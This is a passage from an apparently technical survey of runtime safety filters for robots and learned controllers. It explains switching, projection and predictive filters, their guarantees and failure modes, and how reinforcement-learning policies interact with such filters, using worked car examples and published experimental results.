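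Calculating Z exactly is impractical during operation, so Nguyen and colleagues built a rough approximation called VICS-G. It intervenes mainly when the policy repeats a move that has just failed or is linked to a collision. It then compares alternative actions using the policy's preferences, immediate safety and signs of recent trouble. If an action leads to a dead end but does not trigger this check, VICS-G lets it through.

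Tests of VICS-G covered three kinds of simulated household task, with two policies for each. VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the share of tasks completed stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. A comparison method based only on immediate safety reduced the cost by 36% to 88%. But its completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower, and its episodes were shorter, which left less time for costs to build up.

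The evidence that estimating the future helps is weaker. When Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with and without the estimate, including it lowered average cost in four of the six settings. In another, it raised cost and reduced task completion by three percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reacting to recent failures. A version that actually simulated a few futures at one early decision raised the number of fetching tasks completed without any safety cost from 48 to 52 out of 172. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any version on a physical robot.

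### What the guarantees assume

The calculations for the car assumed an exact model. Engineers can allow for errors in the model by adding a disturbance, an unpredictable outside influence whose size they can bound. A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance within that bound, while a probabilistic guarantee is based on assumptions about how likely different disturbances are and allows a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that many of the events that matter most in driving are rare, and a statistical assessment may miss them.

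Suppose wind or a slope can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. The look-ahead then has to cover every path the car might take. From x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, with the same proposed +0.5, the car stops somewhere between −0.87 and −0.31, so the action still passes. At 1.8 m/s from the same position, a look-ahead that ignores disturbances predicts a stop at −0.11 and accepts the action, but in the worst case the car would end up 0.37 metres past the wall.

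For complicated machines, engineers often cannot compute the exact set of possible future states, so they compute a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box. The monitor then rejects some safe actions, but it accepts no unsafe ones as long as the disturbance stays within its limit.

If a gust exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer applies. The machine may leave the safe set, and the monitor may find no acceptable action. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a recovery controller ready to steer the machine back. If the limit is so generous that it covers the most dangerous movements everyone nearby could make, a robot may hardly move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Some filters adjust the limit as they observe how people behave, but they usually can't guarantee safety for all later time without further assumptions about those people.

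A monitor can also miss unsafe events that happen between samples. If the car moves at 1.5 m/s and a simulation checks its position every tenth of a second, the checked positions are 15 centimetres apart, and a post 10 centimetres wide could fit between two of them. Designers can use smaller steps or enlarge each obstacle by 7.5 centimetres, half the gap.

A barrier condition has a similar weakness. Hsu and colleagues require k to be less than 1 divided by the length of a cycle, so that one cycle cannot use up the whole margin. At ten cycles a second, k must be below 10. But they treat the margin's rate of change as constant during a cycle. With k = 9.9, x1 = −1.375 and x2 = 1.5, the condition just permits an acceleration of +0.65. The car speeds up during the cycle, so the margin shrinks faster than calculated. Even with full braking from then on, the car ends up three millimetres past the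 wall. Adding a small reserve to the condition prevents this.

Most of these methods also assume that the machine's state and surroundings are known. When a robot explores an unmapped building, the monitor can instead treat all unobserved space as an obstacle and accept an action only if the robot could still stop within space already observed to be free. This guarantees safety in the worst case, provided that nothing in the building moves and the sensors never mistake occupied space for free space.

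### Learned monitors

A neural network can approximate the value function for machines with too many variables for a grid, and can work directly from camera images. But it makes mistakes, especially in situations that were rare in its training data. The usual filter accepts an action when the network's predicted safety value is above a fixed threshold. Hsu and colleagues stress that such a filter has no guarantee.

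*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold during operation. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. The standard version assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which is false for a moving machine because each state depends on the one before. The adaptive version continually corrects the margin, so it does not need this assumption.

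After each step, their filter uses the new camera image to recalculate how safe the last action was, and records how far the network had overestimated it. It then sets an allowance q, chosen so that only a fraction α_t of past overestimates were larger. The controller's next action passes if its predicted safety is at least

q + γε + (1 − γ)l

where ε is the safety value the designer wants to preserve, l is the current distance to the nearest obstacle and γ is a constant, 0.98 in the experiments. Otherwise, the filter switches to a learned recovery controller.

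An overestimate larger than q counts as an error. The filter then updates the fraction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − error)

where "error" is 1 or 0, α is the error rate the designer will tolerate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error. After many errors, q becomes infinite and the filter switches to the recovery controller regardless of the prediction.

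In the first experiment, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles to a goal. Huriot and colleagues disturbed its speed, its steering or both, and ran each filter 16 times under the same disturbances. An "unsafe" step here is one where the network's own safety value was too low. The figures are averages per run of about 600 steps:

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Recovery steps, fixed threshold | Recovery steps, adaptive |
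|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Disturbed steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, but it also used the recovery controller more. A higher fixed threshold might have had a similar effect, so this experiment does not show that the adaptation caused the reduction.

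The second experiment, a harder simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, is stronger evidence for adaptation. It used 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With α = 0.4, the adaptive filter averaged 44 unsafe steps, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold, and used the recovery controller slightly less. With α = 0.1, it averaged 20 unsafe steps. But both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with the adaptive one.

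These results do not include actual collisions. The network that evaluated the actions also supplied the safety values used to count unsafe steps, so if it failed to detect an obstacle, a crash into it might not have counted as unsafe.

The formal guarantee has the same limitation, because it concerns the network's safety values, not the true state of the car. It also covers only the long-run error rate. If α_t starts at 0.2, the bound allows up to 137 errors in 600 steps, all of which could occur when the car is closest to an obstacle. The rate is an average over all steps, including those under the recovery controller, so errors could be more frequent while the main controller is active. The guarantee also does not establish that the recovery controller will work. A worst-case guarantee, by contrast, rules out every failure as long as its assumptions hold.

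A filter can use a trained network without relying on it to decide what is safe. In the filters Hsu and colleagues describe, the network generates a recovery manoeuvre, and a look-ahead checks that manoeuvre against every disturbance within the limit. A poor manoeuvre makes the filter intervene more often than necessary, but the worst-case guarantee still holds.

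## How does the filter change the action?

When the monitor rejects a proposed action, the filter has to send something else to the actuators. A switching filter sends the recovery controller's command, and a projection filter sends the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Other designs search for a whole plan, remove options from a list of available actions, or stop the machine.

### Replacing the whole command

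A switching filter follows one rule:

u_act = u_rec if h(x) < ε, and u_des otherwise

Here u_rec is the recovery controller's command and ε is a small positive threshold. For the car driving towards a wall, u_rec is −1 (full braking), and ε can be 0.05. At x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, the margin h is 1.75, so the filter passes a proposed acceleration of +0.5 unchanged. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.4, the margin is 0.04, which is below ε, so the filter applies −1.

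This rule uses only the present state, so the filter has to run often. At 1.5 m/s, an acceleration of +0.5 uses up a margin of 0.05 in 11 milliseconds. A filter that runs ten times a second must either use a larger threshold or check the predicted next state instead.

Suppose the filter runs fast enough and the controller keeps proposing +0.5 from the first state. The car accelerates for 0.36 seconds and reaches 1.68 m/s. The filter then brakes fully, and the car stops 2.5 centimetres from the wall.

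### Moving to the nearest permitted command

A projection filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u within the actuator limits,
subject to a_i(x)·u + b_i(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

The double bars stand for the size of the difference. Each constraint is a barrier condition, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. The constraints are linear in u if the machine's rates of change are also linear in u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

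For the car, the simplest barrier condition (k = 1) says that h may shrink no faster than h per second. Since h changes at −2·x2·(1 + u), the condition becomes

u ≤ h/(2·x2) − 1

At x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.5, the limit is 1.75/3 − 1 = −0.417. The proposed +0.5 is above it, so the filter applies −0.417. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.4, the limit is 0.04/2.8 − 1 = −0.986.

The two filters output nearly the same action close to the wall, but two metres away the projection filter brakes while the other lets the car accelerate. Accelerating there is safe for the moment, and the projection filter would also allow it with k = 3. The projection filter therefore makes the smallest change that satisfies its barrier condition, which can be larger than the smallest change that keeps the car safe.

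If the controller keeps proposing +0.5 and the filter updates continuously with k = 1, the car is 76 centimetres from the wall after one second and moving at 0.94 m/s. After three seconds it is about 4.5 centimetres away and moving at about 4.5 centimetres per second. In the model, it keeps moving forward without ever reaching the wall.

When a robot can move in more than one direction, projection can keep the harmless part of a command. Suppose the robot proposes to move at 1 m/s towards a wall and 0.5 m/s along it, and the constraint allows only 0.2 m/s towards the wall. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot can still move past the wall. A switching filter would discard both parts of the command.

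When engineers have no formula for the margin, the filter can simulate the recovery manoeuvre and constrain each of several points along the simulated path. It must also calculate how a small change now would shift those later points, which requires a recovery controller whose commands vary smoothly.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated two versions each of the switching and projection filters on the car, one using a precomputed margin and the other a simulated recovery. The car started at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, and the controller proposed full throttle throughout. All four filters kept the car within similar limits, though the projection filters were slightly more cautious. Projection with a precomputed margin was the only version that did not need a recovery controller.

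### Changing only the first step of a plan

A predictive filter plans a sequence of commands and applies only the first. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learning. In each cycle it looks for N commands, u_0 to u_{N−1}, that

minimise ‖u_des − u_0‖

subject to four requirements:

- the predicted states follow from the current state according to the model;
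- every predicted state obeys the safety rules;
- every command is within the actuator limits;
- the last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe.

Only the first command has to resemble the proposed one. The others can be any commands that bring the machine to safety, so the filter can find recoveries that a filter limited to a fixed manoeuvre would miss.

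For the car at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.4, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the filter's first command is −0.853. Under the plan, the car would then brake fully and stop exactly at the wall. Braking fully from the start would have stopped it two centimetres short, so the filter uses that margin to stay closer to the controller's request.

| State of the car | Switching, ε = 0.05 | Projection, k = 1 | Predictive, 0.1 s cycle |
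|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −2, x2 = 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.417 | +0.5 |
| x1 = −1, x2 = 1.4 | −1 | −0.986 | −0.853 |

These figures assume a perfect model. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version tightens the safety rules for later steps in the plan, where predictions are less certain, so that the real machine satisfies the original rules with a chosen probability.

### Deleting options and stopping

If a controller chooses from a short list, the filter can delete the forbidden options. When the controller assigns a probability p to each action, the filter sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest:

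new p(a) = p(a) / (total p of the permitted actions)

When the warehouse robot is three cells from its charger with four units of charge, its controller might assign probabilities of 0.6 to moving further away, 0.3 to heading back and 0.1 to waiting. Moving away is forbidden, so the filter removes it and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 for heading back and 0.25 for waiting. If the controller chooses only after this step, it never proposes a forbidden action, so an investigator would need the original probabilities to see what the filter changed.

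The simplest replacement action is to stop. Stopping works for a slow robot on a floor, but it can leave a robot arm holding a metal object just above a battery.

### A projection filter on a robot arm

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a projection filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, without retraining it.

At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points, and a second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The margin h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter runs 20 times a second with k = 10, and in each cycle it applies the command closest to the policy's that satisfies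 the barrier condition. Computing that command takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

Hu and colleagues tested it on 1,600 simulated episodes of household tasks with added obstacles. The figures below are for the version that controls both the position and the rotation of the gripper:

| Task group | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
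|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Completion rose in three groups. Hu and colleagues attribute this to avoiding collisions, since a knocked-over obstacle can hide or block the object the robot needs. In the group of longer tasks, completion fell by eight percentage points. The filter's corrections can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, a problem that arises from the interaction between filter and policy.

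The design comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the software has picked the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent, and it does not cover the rest of the arm. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors and partly to the unguarded arm.

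A later test by other researchers supports the main result. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) ran AEGIS on the same benchmark with a different vision-language model. Collisions fell from 83.4% of episodes to 30.8%, close to the original finding. Task completion rose from 60.0% to 64.9%, about half the original gain. The benchmark counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre in total, so some of these collisions only disturbed the obstacle slightly.

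Agarwal and Raghunathan also built a filter with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. In a controlled comparison, the extra coverage reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. When they gave the filter the exact shape and motion of the hazard, 14.4% of episodes still ended in collision, so perception errors cannot explain all the failures.

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so it keeps correcting actions around the original position even if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter of this kind with one that updates every object's position in each cycle. With moving obstacles, the average collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with the obstacle's position fixed at the start and 27% with updates.

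### Chatter and abrupt commands

The output of a switching filter can jump when its input barely changes. With the car moving at 1.4 m/s, the filter passes +0.5 if h is 0.051 but applies −1 if h is 0.049. A little sensor noise can make the command alternate between the two, which is one cause of chatter. For the same two readings, the projection filter's command changes only from −0.9818 to −0.9825.

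Hysteresis and latching reduce chatter by making the filter slower to hand control back. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest blending the two commands as the margin shrinks, which makes the takeover more gradual. Halfway through the blending zone, the car would receive the average of +0.5 and −1, which is −0.25. Blending needs its own safety check, because if the controller steers left around a post and the recovery controller steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

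A projection filter can also be abrupt if k is high. A low k gives gentler corrections, but they start earlier and interrupt the controller more.

### Actuator limits and problems with no solution

Actuators can't carry out commands beyond their limits, so a clamp usually replaces any such command with the limit itself. But clamping after the filter's projection can produce an action that violates the safety constraints the projection enforced.

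Suppose a machine has two thrusters, each with commands from −1 to 1, and the barrier condition requires u1 + 2·u2 ≤ −2. If the controller proposes (1, 0), the nearest command that satisfies this condition is (0.4, −1.2). Clamping that command to the thruster limits gives (0.4, −1), which breaks the condition because 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, which is greater than −2. If the limits are included as constraints in the solver, it finds (0, −1), which satisfies both the condition and the limits.

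Smooth clamps avoid sudden changes in slope, which helps filters that simulate a recovery, but they also alter commands that are already within the limits. For example, the commonly used tanh function turns full braking of −1 into −0.76, so engineers have to verify the recovery with the weaker command.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. If the car is two metres from the wall at 2.5 m/s, it is outside the safe set and h is −2.25. The barrier condition with k = 1 requires an acceleration of −1.45 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only −1 m/s².

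Constraints can also conflict inside the safe set. Suppose the wall requires an acceleration of −0.986 or lower, while a vehicle close behind requires −0.5 or higher. No acceleration meets both requirements, although each can be met alone. Hobbs and colleagues say that a command satisfying the constraints must exist in every safe state, but their formula tests each constraint separately. This is enough for one constraint but would miss this conflict.

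Published filters respond to this situation very differently. The projection filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) found no adequate correction in 9% of its interventions.

| Source | What happens when there is no solution |
|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | A recovery controller takes over (their advice to designers) |
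| Wabersich and Zeilinger | The machine follows its last valid plan, then the terminal set's controller takes over |
| Park and colleagues | Emergency stop |
| Cao and colleagues | The arm holds its position |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | The robot carries out the unfiltered command, and the software logs this |

Following the last valid plan is the strongest of these options because the filter has already checked that the plan leads to safety, though that check still depends on the model. An emergency stop or a hold is safe only if standing still is safe. Agarwal and Raghunathan's choice applies the proposed action unchanged, which gives no protection in that cycle, so they treat their filter's benefit as measured in tests, not guaranteed. A record that compared only the proposed and applied actions would look as if the filter had found no danger.

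### Deadlock

A filter can keep a machine safe and also prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a post and its controller always heads straight for the goal. When the robot is close to the post, a projection filter removes the forward movement from the command. The command contains no other movement, so the robot stops. In the next cycle the controller gets the same input and outputs the same command, so the robot stays stuck.

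Changing something between cycles can break the loop. The filter can back the robot away, or report the route as blocked so the planner searches for another. A timer can alert a human operator if the robot makes no progress. VICS-G, the household-robot filter, is also designed to break such loops by reacting when a policy repeats a failed move.

In Agarwal and Raghunathan's results, episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but did not finish its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% when the filter guarded the wrist and forearm. This increase does not establish that the filter made the robot get stuck in deadlock more often, because total failures hardly changed, from 40.0% to 38.4%. Most of the increase occurred because fewer of the failures also involved a collision.

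### Is the smallest change the best?

Designers favour small corrections because the controller's command usually serves a purpose, and a small correction preserves most of it. They partly choose what counts as small. For example, the filter that Park and colleagues built measures a correction as the squared change in the gripper's movement plus a weight W times the squared change in its rotation. With a high W, the filter tends to divert the gripper rather than twist it, and a low W has the opposite effect.

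Cao and colleagues tested the principle in simulation. A robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy, carried an object past a battery with two exposed terminals. A conductive object that connects both terminals can cause a short circuit, so they counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both at once.

The filter predicted the object's position over the next three cycles and rejected any command that broke its clearance rule. Cao and colleagues then compared four responses:

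- Holding cancels the commanded movement.
- Retreat moves the object in the permitted direction that gains the most clearance.
- Barrier projection looks for the permitted command closest to the original.
- Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original, and takes the first permitted one.

The table gives the results for the rule that rejects commands that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. Each comparison used 192 matched episodes.

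| Response | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Cycles with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding reduced task completion the most and was no safer than retreat. It also intervened ten times as often, as one would expect if the arm stayed beside the battery while the policy repeated the rejected command.

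Projection and sampled search, the two methods that stay close to the original command, had much higher hazard rates than retreat. Under the three clearance rules tested, the rate was 8.9 to 14.1 percentage points higher with projection and 14.8 to 32.8 points higher with sampled search. Neither method completed significantly more tasks than retreat.

Cao and colleagues explain that a small correction keeps the object near the boundary, where it has repeated chances to cross. The same is true of the car creeping towards its wall. When the researchers loosened the projection under one rule so that each step could use up to 90% of the remaining clearance instead of 50%, the hazard rate rose from 10.9% to 17.7%.

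The benefit over no filter is less certain than it appears in the table. In the paired comparisons, retreat reduced hazards by about 20 percentage points and projection reduced them by 5.7 to 9.8 points. Of the projection results, only the largest was statistically significant. These reductions are smaller than the differences in the table and imply an unfiltered hazard rate closer to 21% in the matched episodes.

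The comparison also favours retreat because Cao and colleagues chose the clearance margins from tests that used retreat, then kept them fixed for the other responses. One of the rules forbade only positions within 10 millimetres of either terminal. A projection filter could therefore hold the object 15 millimetres from both terminals, satisfy the rule and still have a hazard recorded. A wider margin might have removed much of the difference.

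Another test, which varied the battery's position between episodes, gives this explanation some support. In this test, the rule kept the object at least 10 millimetres from both terminals and at least 30 millimetres from at least one of them. Hazards remained in 2.6% of episodes with sampled search, compared with 0.5% with retreat and 11.5% without a filter. Sampled search completed 74.5% of tasks, and retreat completed 70.3%. The layouts had changed as well as the margin, so the improvement may not come from the margin alone.

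With a second policy, which carried a bowl past the battery, task completion and hazards were exactly the same with projection as without the filter. Retreat under the same rule lowered the hazard rate from 9.4% to 6.2%. In all these tests, the filter received simulated geometry and there was no live battery. For hazards that depend on distance, the results favour moving away over making the smallest correction, at least when the margin around the hazard is narrow.

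## How do a learned controller and its filter affect each other?

A filter changes the experience that a learned controller learns from. When the filter changes an action during training, engineers must decide whether the controller should learn from the action it proposed or the one the machine carried out. In operation, a correction can take the machine into situations that the training data didn't cover.

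### Which action goes into the training data?

In reinforcement learning, the program stores each step as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It uses these records to adjust its policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state.

The car is one metre from the wall and moving at 1.4 m/s when a switching filter replaces a proposed acceleration of +0.5 m/s² with full braking of −1 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car is 0.865 metres from the wall and moving at 1.3 m/s. If the reward is the distance covered, the reward for this step is 0.135. Designers may also subtract a penalty, here 0.5, when the filter corrects an action.

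| What the program stores | Action | Reward | Lesson for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +0.5 | 0.135 | Asking to accelerate here does no harm |
| Proposed action, with penalty | +0.5 | −0.365 | Asking to accelerate here is costly |
| Applied action | −1 | 0.135 | Braking here slows the car |
| Both | +0.5 and −1 | −0.365 and 0.135 | Braking is better than asking to accelerate |

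The next state is the same in every record. If the program stores only the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the environment the policy learns about. This filter replaces every proposal in this state with full braking, so proposals of +1, +0.5 and −0.3 all have the same result. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this gives the learner little information about how to avoid the next correction. A penalty for corrections gives it some information, because only a proposal of full braking avoids the penalty.

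Recording the applied action keeps the data accurate about the physics, but the policy learns nothing about what +0.5 would have done. The applied action is also less suited to on-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learn from actions that the current policy has just chosen. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that the policy did not choose.

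Another option is to store the applied action along with a simulated result of the proposed one. The simulation would predict that the car reaches a state from which it cannot stop in time. The policy could then learn that the proposed action is dangerous without the car having to take it.

### Do policies come to depend on the filter?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using 88 set-ups and ten random starting points for each. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. For docking, they tested switching and projection filters, each with either a precomputed safe set or a simulated recovery. They then evaluated every policy with the filter on and off.

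They call a policy dependent if it needs the filter to behave safely and succeed. They found that training with a filter sometimes causes dependence. The table shows results for PPO policies on two-dimensional docking, with a switching filter that simulates the recovery. Violations are steps in which the spacecraft broke a safety rule.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per episode, filter on | Violations per episode, filter off |
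|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.4% | 26.6% | 190.7 | 143.9 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91.0% | 92.7% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Filter, proposed action stored | 92.0% | 34.1% | 137.1 | 147.8 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73.1% | 46.0% | 108.1 | 147.6 |
| Filter, applied action stored | 2.3% | 0.0% | 456.0 | 90.1 |

Policies trained with the filter and without a penalty performed as well as the best group when the filter was on, but only about a third of their attempts succeeded when it was off. Policies that had never trained with a filter also did much worse without one, because they had never learned to respect the speed limit. A drop in performance when the filter is removed therefore does not by itself show that training with a filter caused the dependence.

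The penalty for interventions did not prevent dependence here, perhaps because it was so small. In the docking tasks, an intervention reduced the reward by 0.001 per step, while exceeding the maximum speed without a filter reduced it by at least 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. In three-dimensional docking, the same training method produced policies that docked in 89.0% of attempts with the filter and 91.9% without it. Some policies became dependent while others from the same set-up did not, so the random starting point also mattered.

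Storing the applied action worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. SAC policies trained the same way lasted all 200 steps in both tests, which fits the difference between on-policy algorithms like PPO and off-policy ones like SAC. Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results support this only weakly, because SAC policies rarely docked even with the filter on, and many broke the speed limit for hundreds of steps with it off.

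Overall, the most reliable method was to train without a filter and penalise violations. That is acceptable in simulation, but on a physical machine the violations would be real. When training itself must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalising the controller whenever the filter intervenes.

### Which kind of correction is easiest to learn from?

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of keeping actions safe during training: replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones, projection, and masking, which lets the policy choose only from safe actions. All three used the same precomputed safe set and were tested on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random starting points for each.

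All three methods prevented every violation, while policies training on the quadrotor without a filter broke the safety rules. Replacement earned the highest reward on average, possibly because random replacement spreads the learner's attempts across the whole permitted range. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of that range, so the learner tries edge actions far more often than others.

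Replacement also intervened less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues report that replacement relied less on the safety mechanism than masking did, too, but the figures for these two methods are not directly comparable. They measured masking by the size of the permitted set, and replacement and projection by the share of steps altered.

On the quadrotor, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. That reward was also higher than the unfiltered policies' average. Storing the applied action, or both actions, seemed to help with projection but made replacement worse. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests, however, PPO policies failed even with projection when the program stored the applied action. The average over five algorithms may hide such failures.

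In both studies, which used small simulated tasks, penalizing the controller for being corrected usually helped. Later work supports training with a filter but does not establish how much the filter contributes to the learned policy. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits are better because they reduce communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. Because the experiment removed both at once, it cannot separate their effects.

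### Blending instead of switching

A switching filter creates another difficulty for learning. While the recovery controller is in charge, small changes to the policy have no effect on the applied action, so the algorithm cannot calculate which changes would improve the result. AutoSafe, the method that Cao, Zhao and colleagues propose, blends the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_rec

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary:

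λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, and p is a positive number that the system learns. Suppose the proposed acceleration is +0.5, the recovery command is −1 and m is 0.5. With p = 2, λ is 0.27 and the applied acceleration is about +0.10. With p = 5, λ is 0.08 and the applied acceleration is +0.39, so a higher p delays the correction.

Blending also reduces the random variation that the learner adds to its commands to explore. At λ = 0.27, the variation shrinks by 27%, so the learner explores less as the machine nears danger. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe gives the recovery controller full control, so the safety guarantee still depends on that controller.

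The next table gives each method's average reward, followed by its number of safety violations, over five runs. All the methods shown used SAC.

| Simulated task | No filter | Switching filter | Projection filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479; 74 | 385; 0 | 448; 44 | 478; 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −155; 24 | −124; 0 | −143; 13 | −131; 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6; 2,437 | 17.5; 50 | 132; 877 | 741; 0 |
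| Four-legged robot | 602; 1,896 | 1,881; 0.2 | 13; 17,502 | 2,015; 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task and a large advantage on the quadrotor. The other results were closer. The switching filter scored higher on glucose control, also without violations. On the four-legged robot, AutoSafe led by about 135 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 758 for AutoSafe and 462 for the switching filter).

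In a separate cart-pole test, the recovery controller's goal could differ from the task's. The controller always pulled the cart to the centre, while the task was to hold it there or 10 or 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching and an off-centre target, interventions became less frequent until about 20,000 steps, then levelled off. At about the same time, the error in the learner's estimates of future reward rose sharply. With blending, λ kept falling. It also fell over three training runs on a physical cart-pole, while performance improved.

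A falling λ may mean that the policy is staying further from the boundary, but λ also falls at the same margin if the system learns a higher p. The fall alone therefore does not prove that the policy's own proposals have become safer. Cao, Zhao and colleagues found that p rose as the conflict between the two goals grew.

### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

Many vision-language-action policies learn by imitating human demonstrations and may never train with a filter. Corrections from a filter such as AEGIS, the projection filter for robot arms, can then push the robot into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. The policy's next proposals may be poor even when the correction was safe.

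In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a physical robot arm with two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They used a projection filter based on AEGIS.

Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were the same in every version, and the other 150 came from one of three sets. The standard set used direct paths, with obstacles present but out of the way. The varied set had no obstacles but included curved paths and paths to either side. The avoidance set showed the robot going over or around an obstacle in its path. The figures are the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task:

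| Policy and task | Standard, no filter | Standard, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every unfiltered trial in the table involved a collision, and no filtered trial did. With standard training, however, the filter reduced task completion in three of the four cases. Training on varied demonstrations restored much of the lost performance, even though the demonstrations contained no obstacles. One trial is worth five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

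The gain came from the variety of the demonstrations, since their number was the same. In the sponge task, success also rose as the number of routes in the avoidance set increased from one to three, with no extra data. When Huang and colleagues changed the obstacle's size, type or position, both sets still beat the standard one by at least 20 percentage points.

Their mathematical argument compares the states in the demonstrations with those the robot visits under the filter. Let p_0 be the distribution of states in the standard demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the additional ones and p_S the distribution under the filter. A training set with a share β of additional demonstrations has the distribution

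(1 − β)·p_0 + β·p_v

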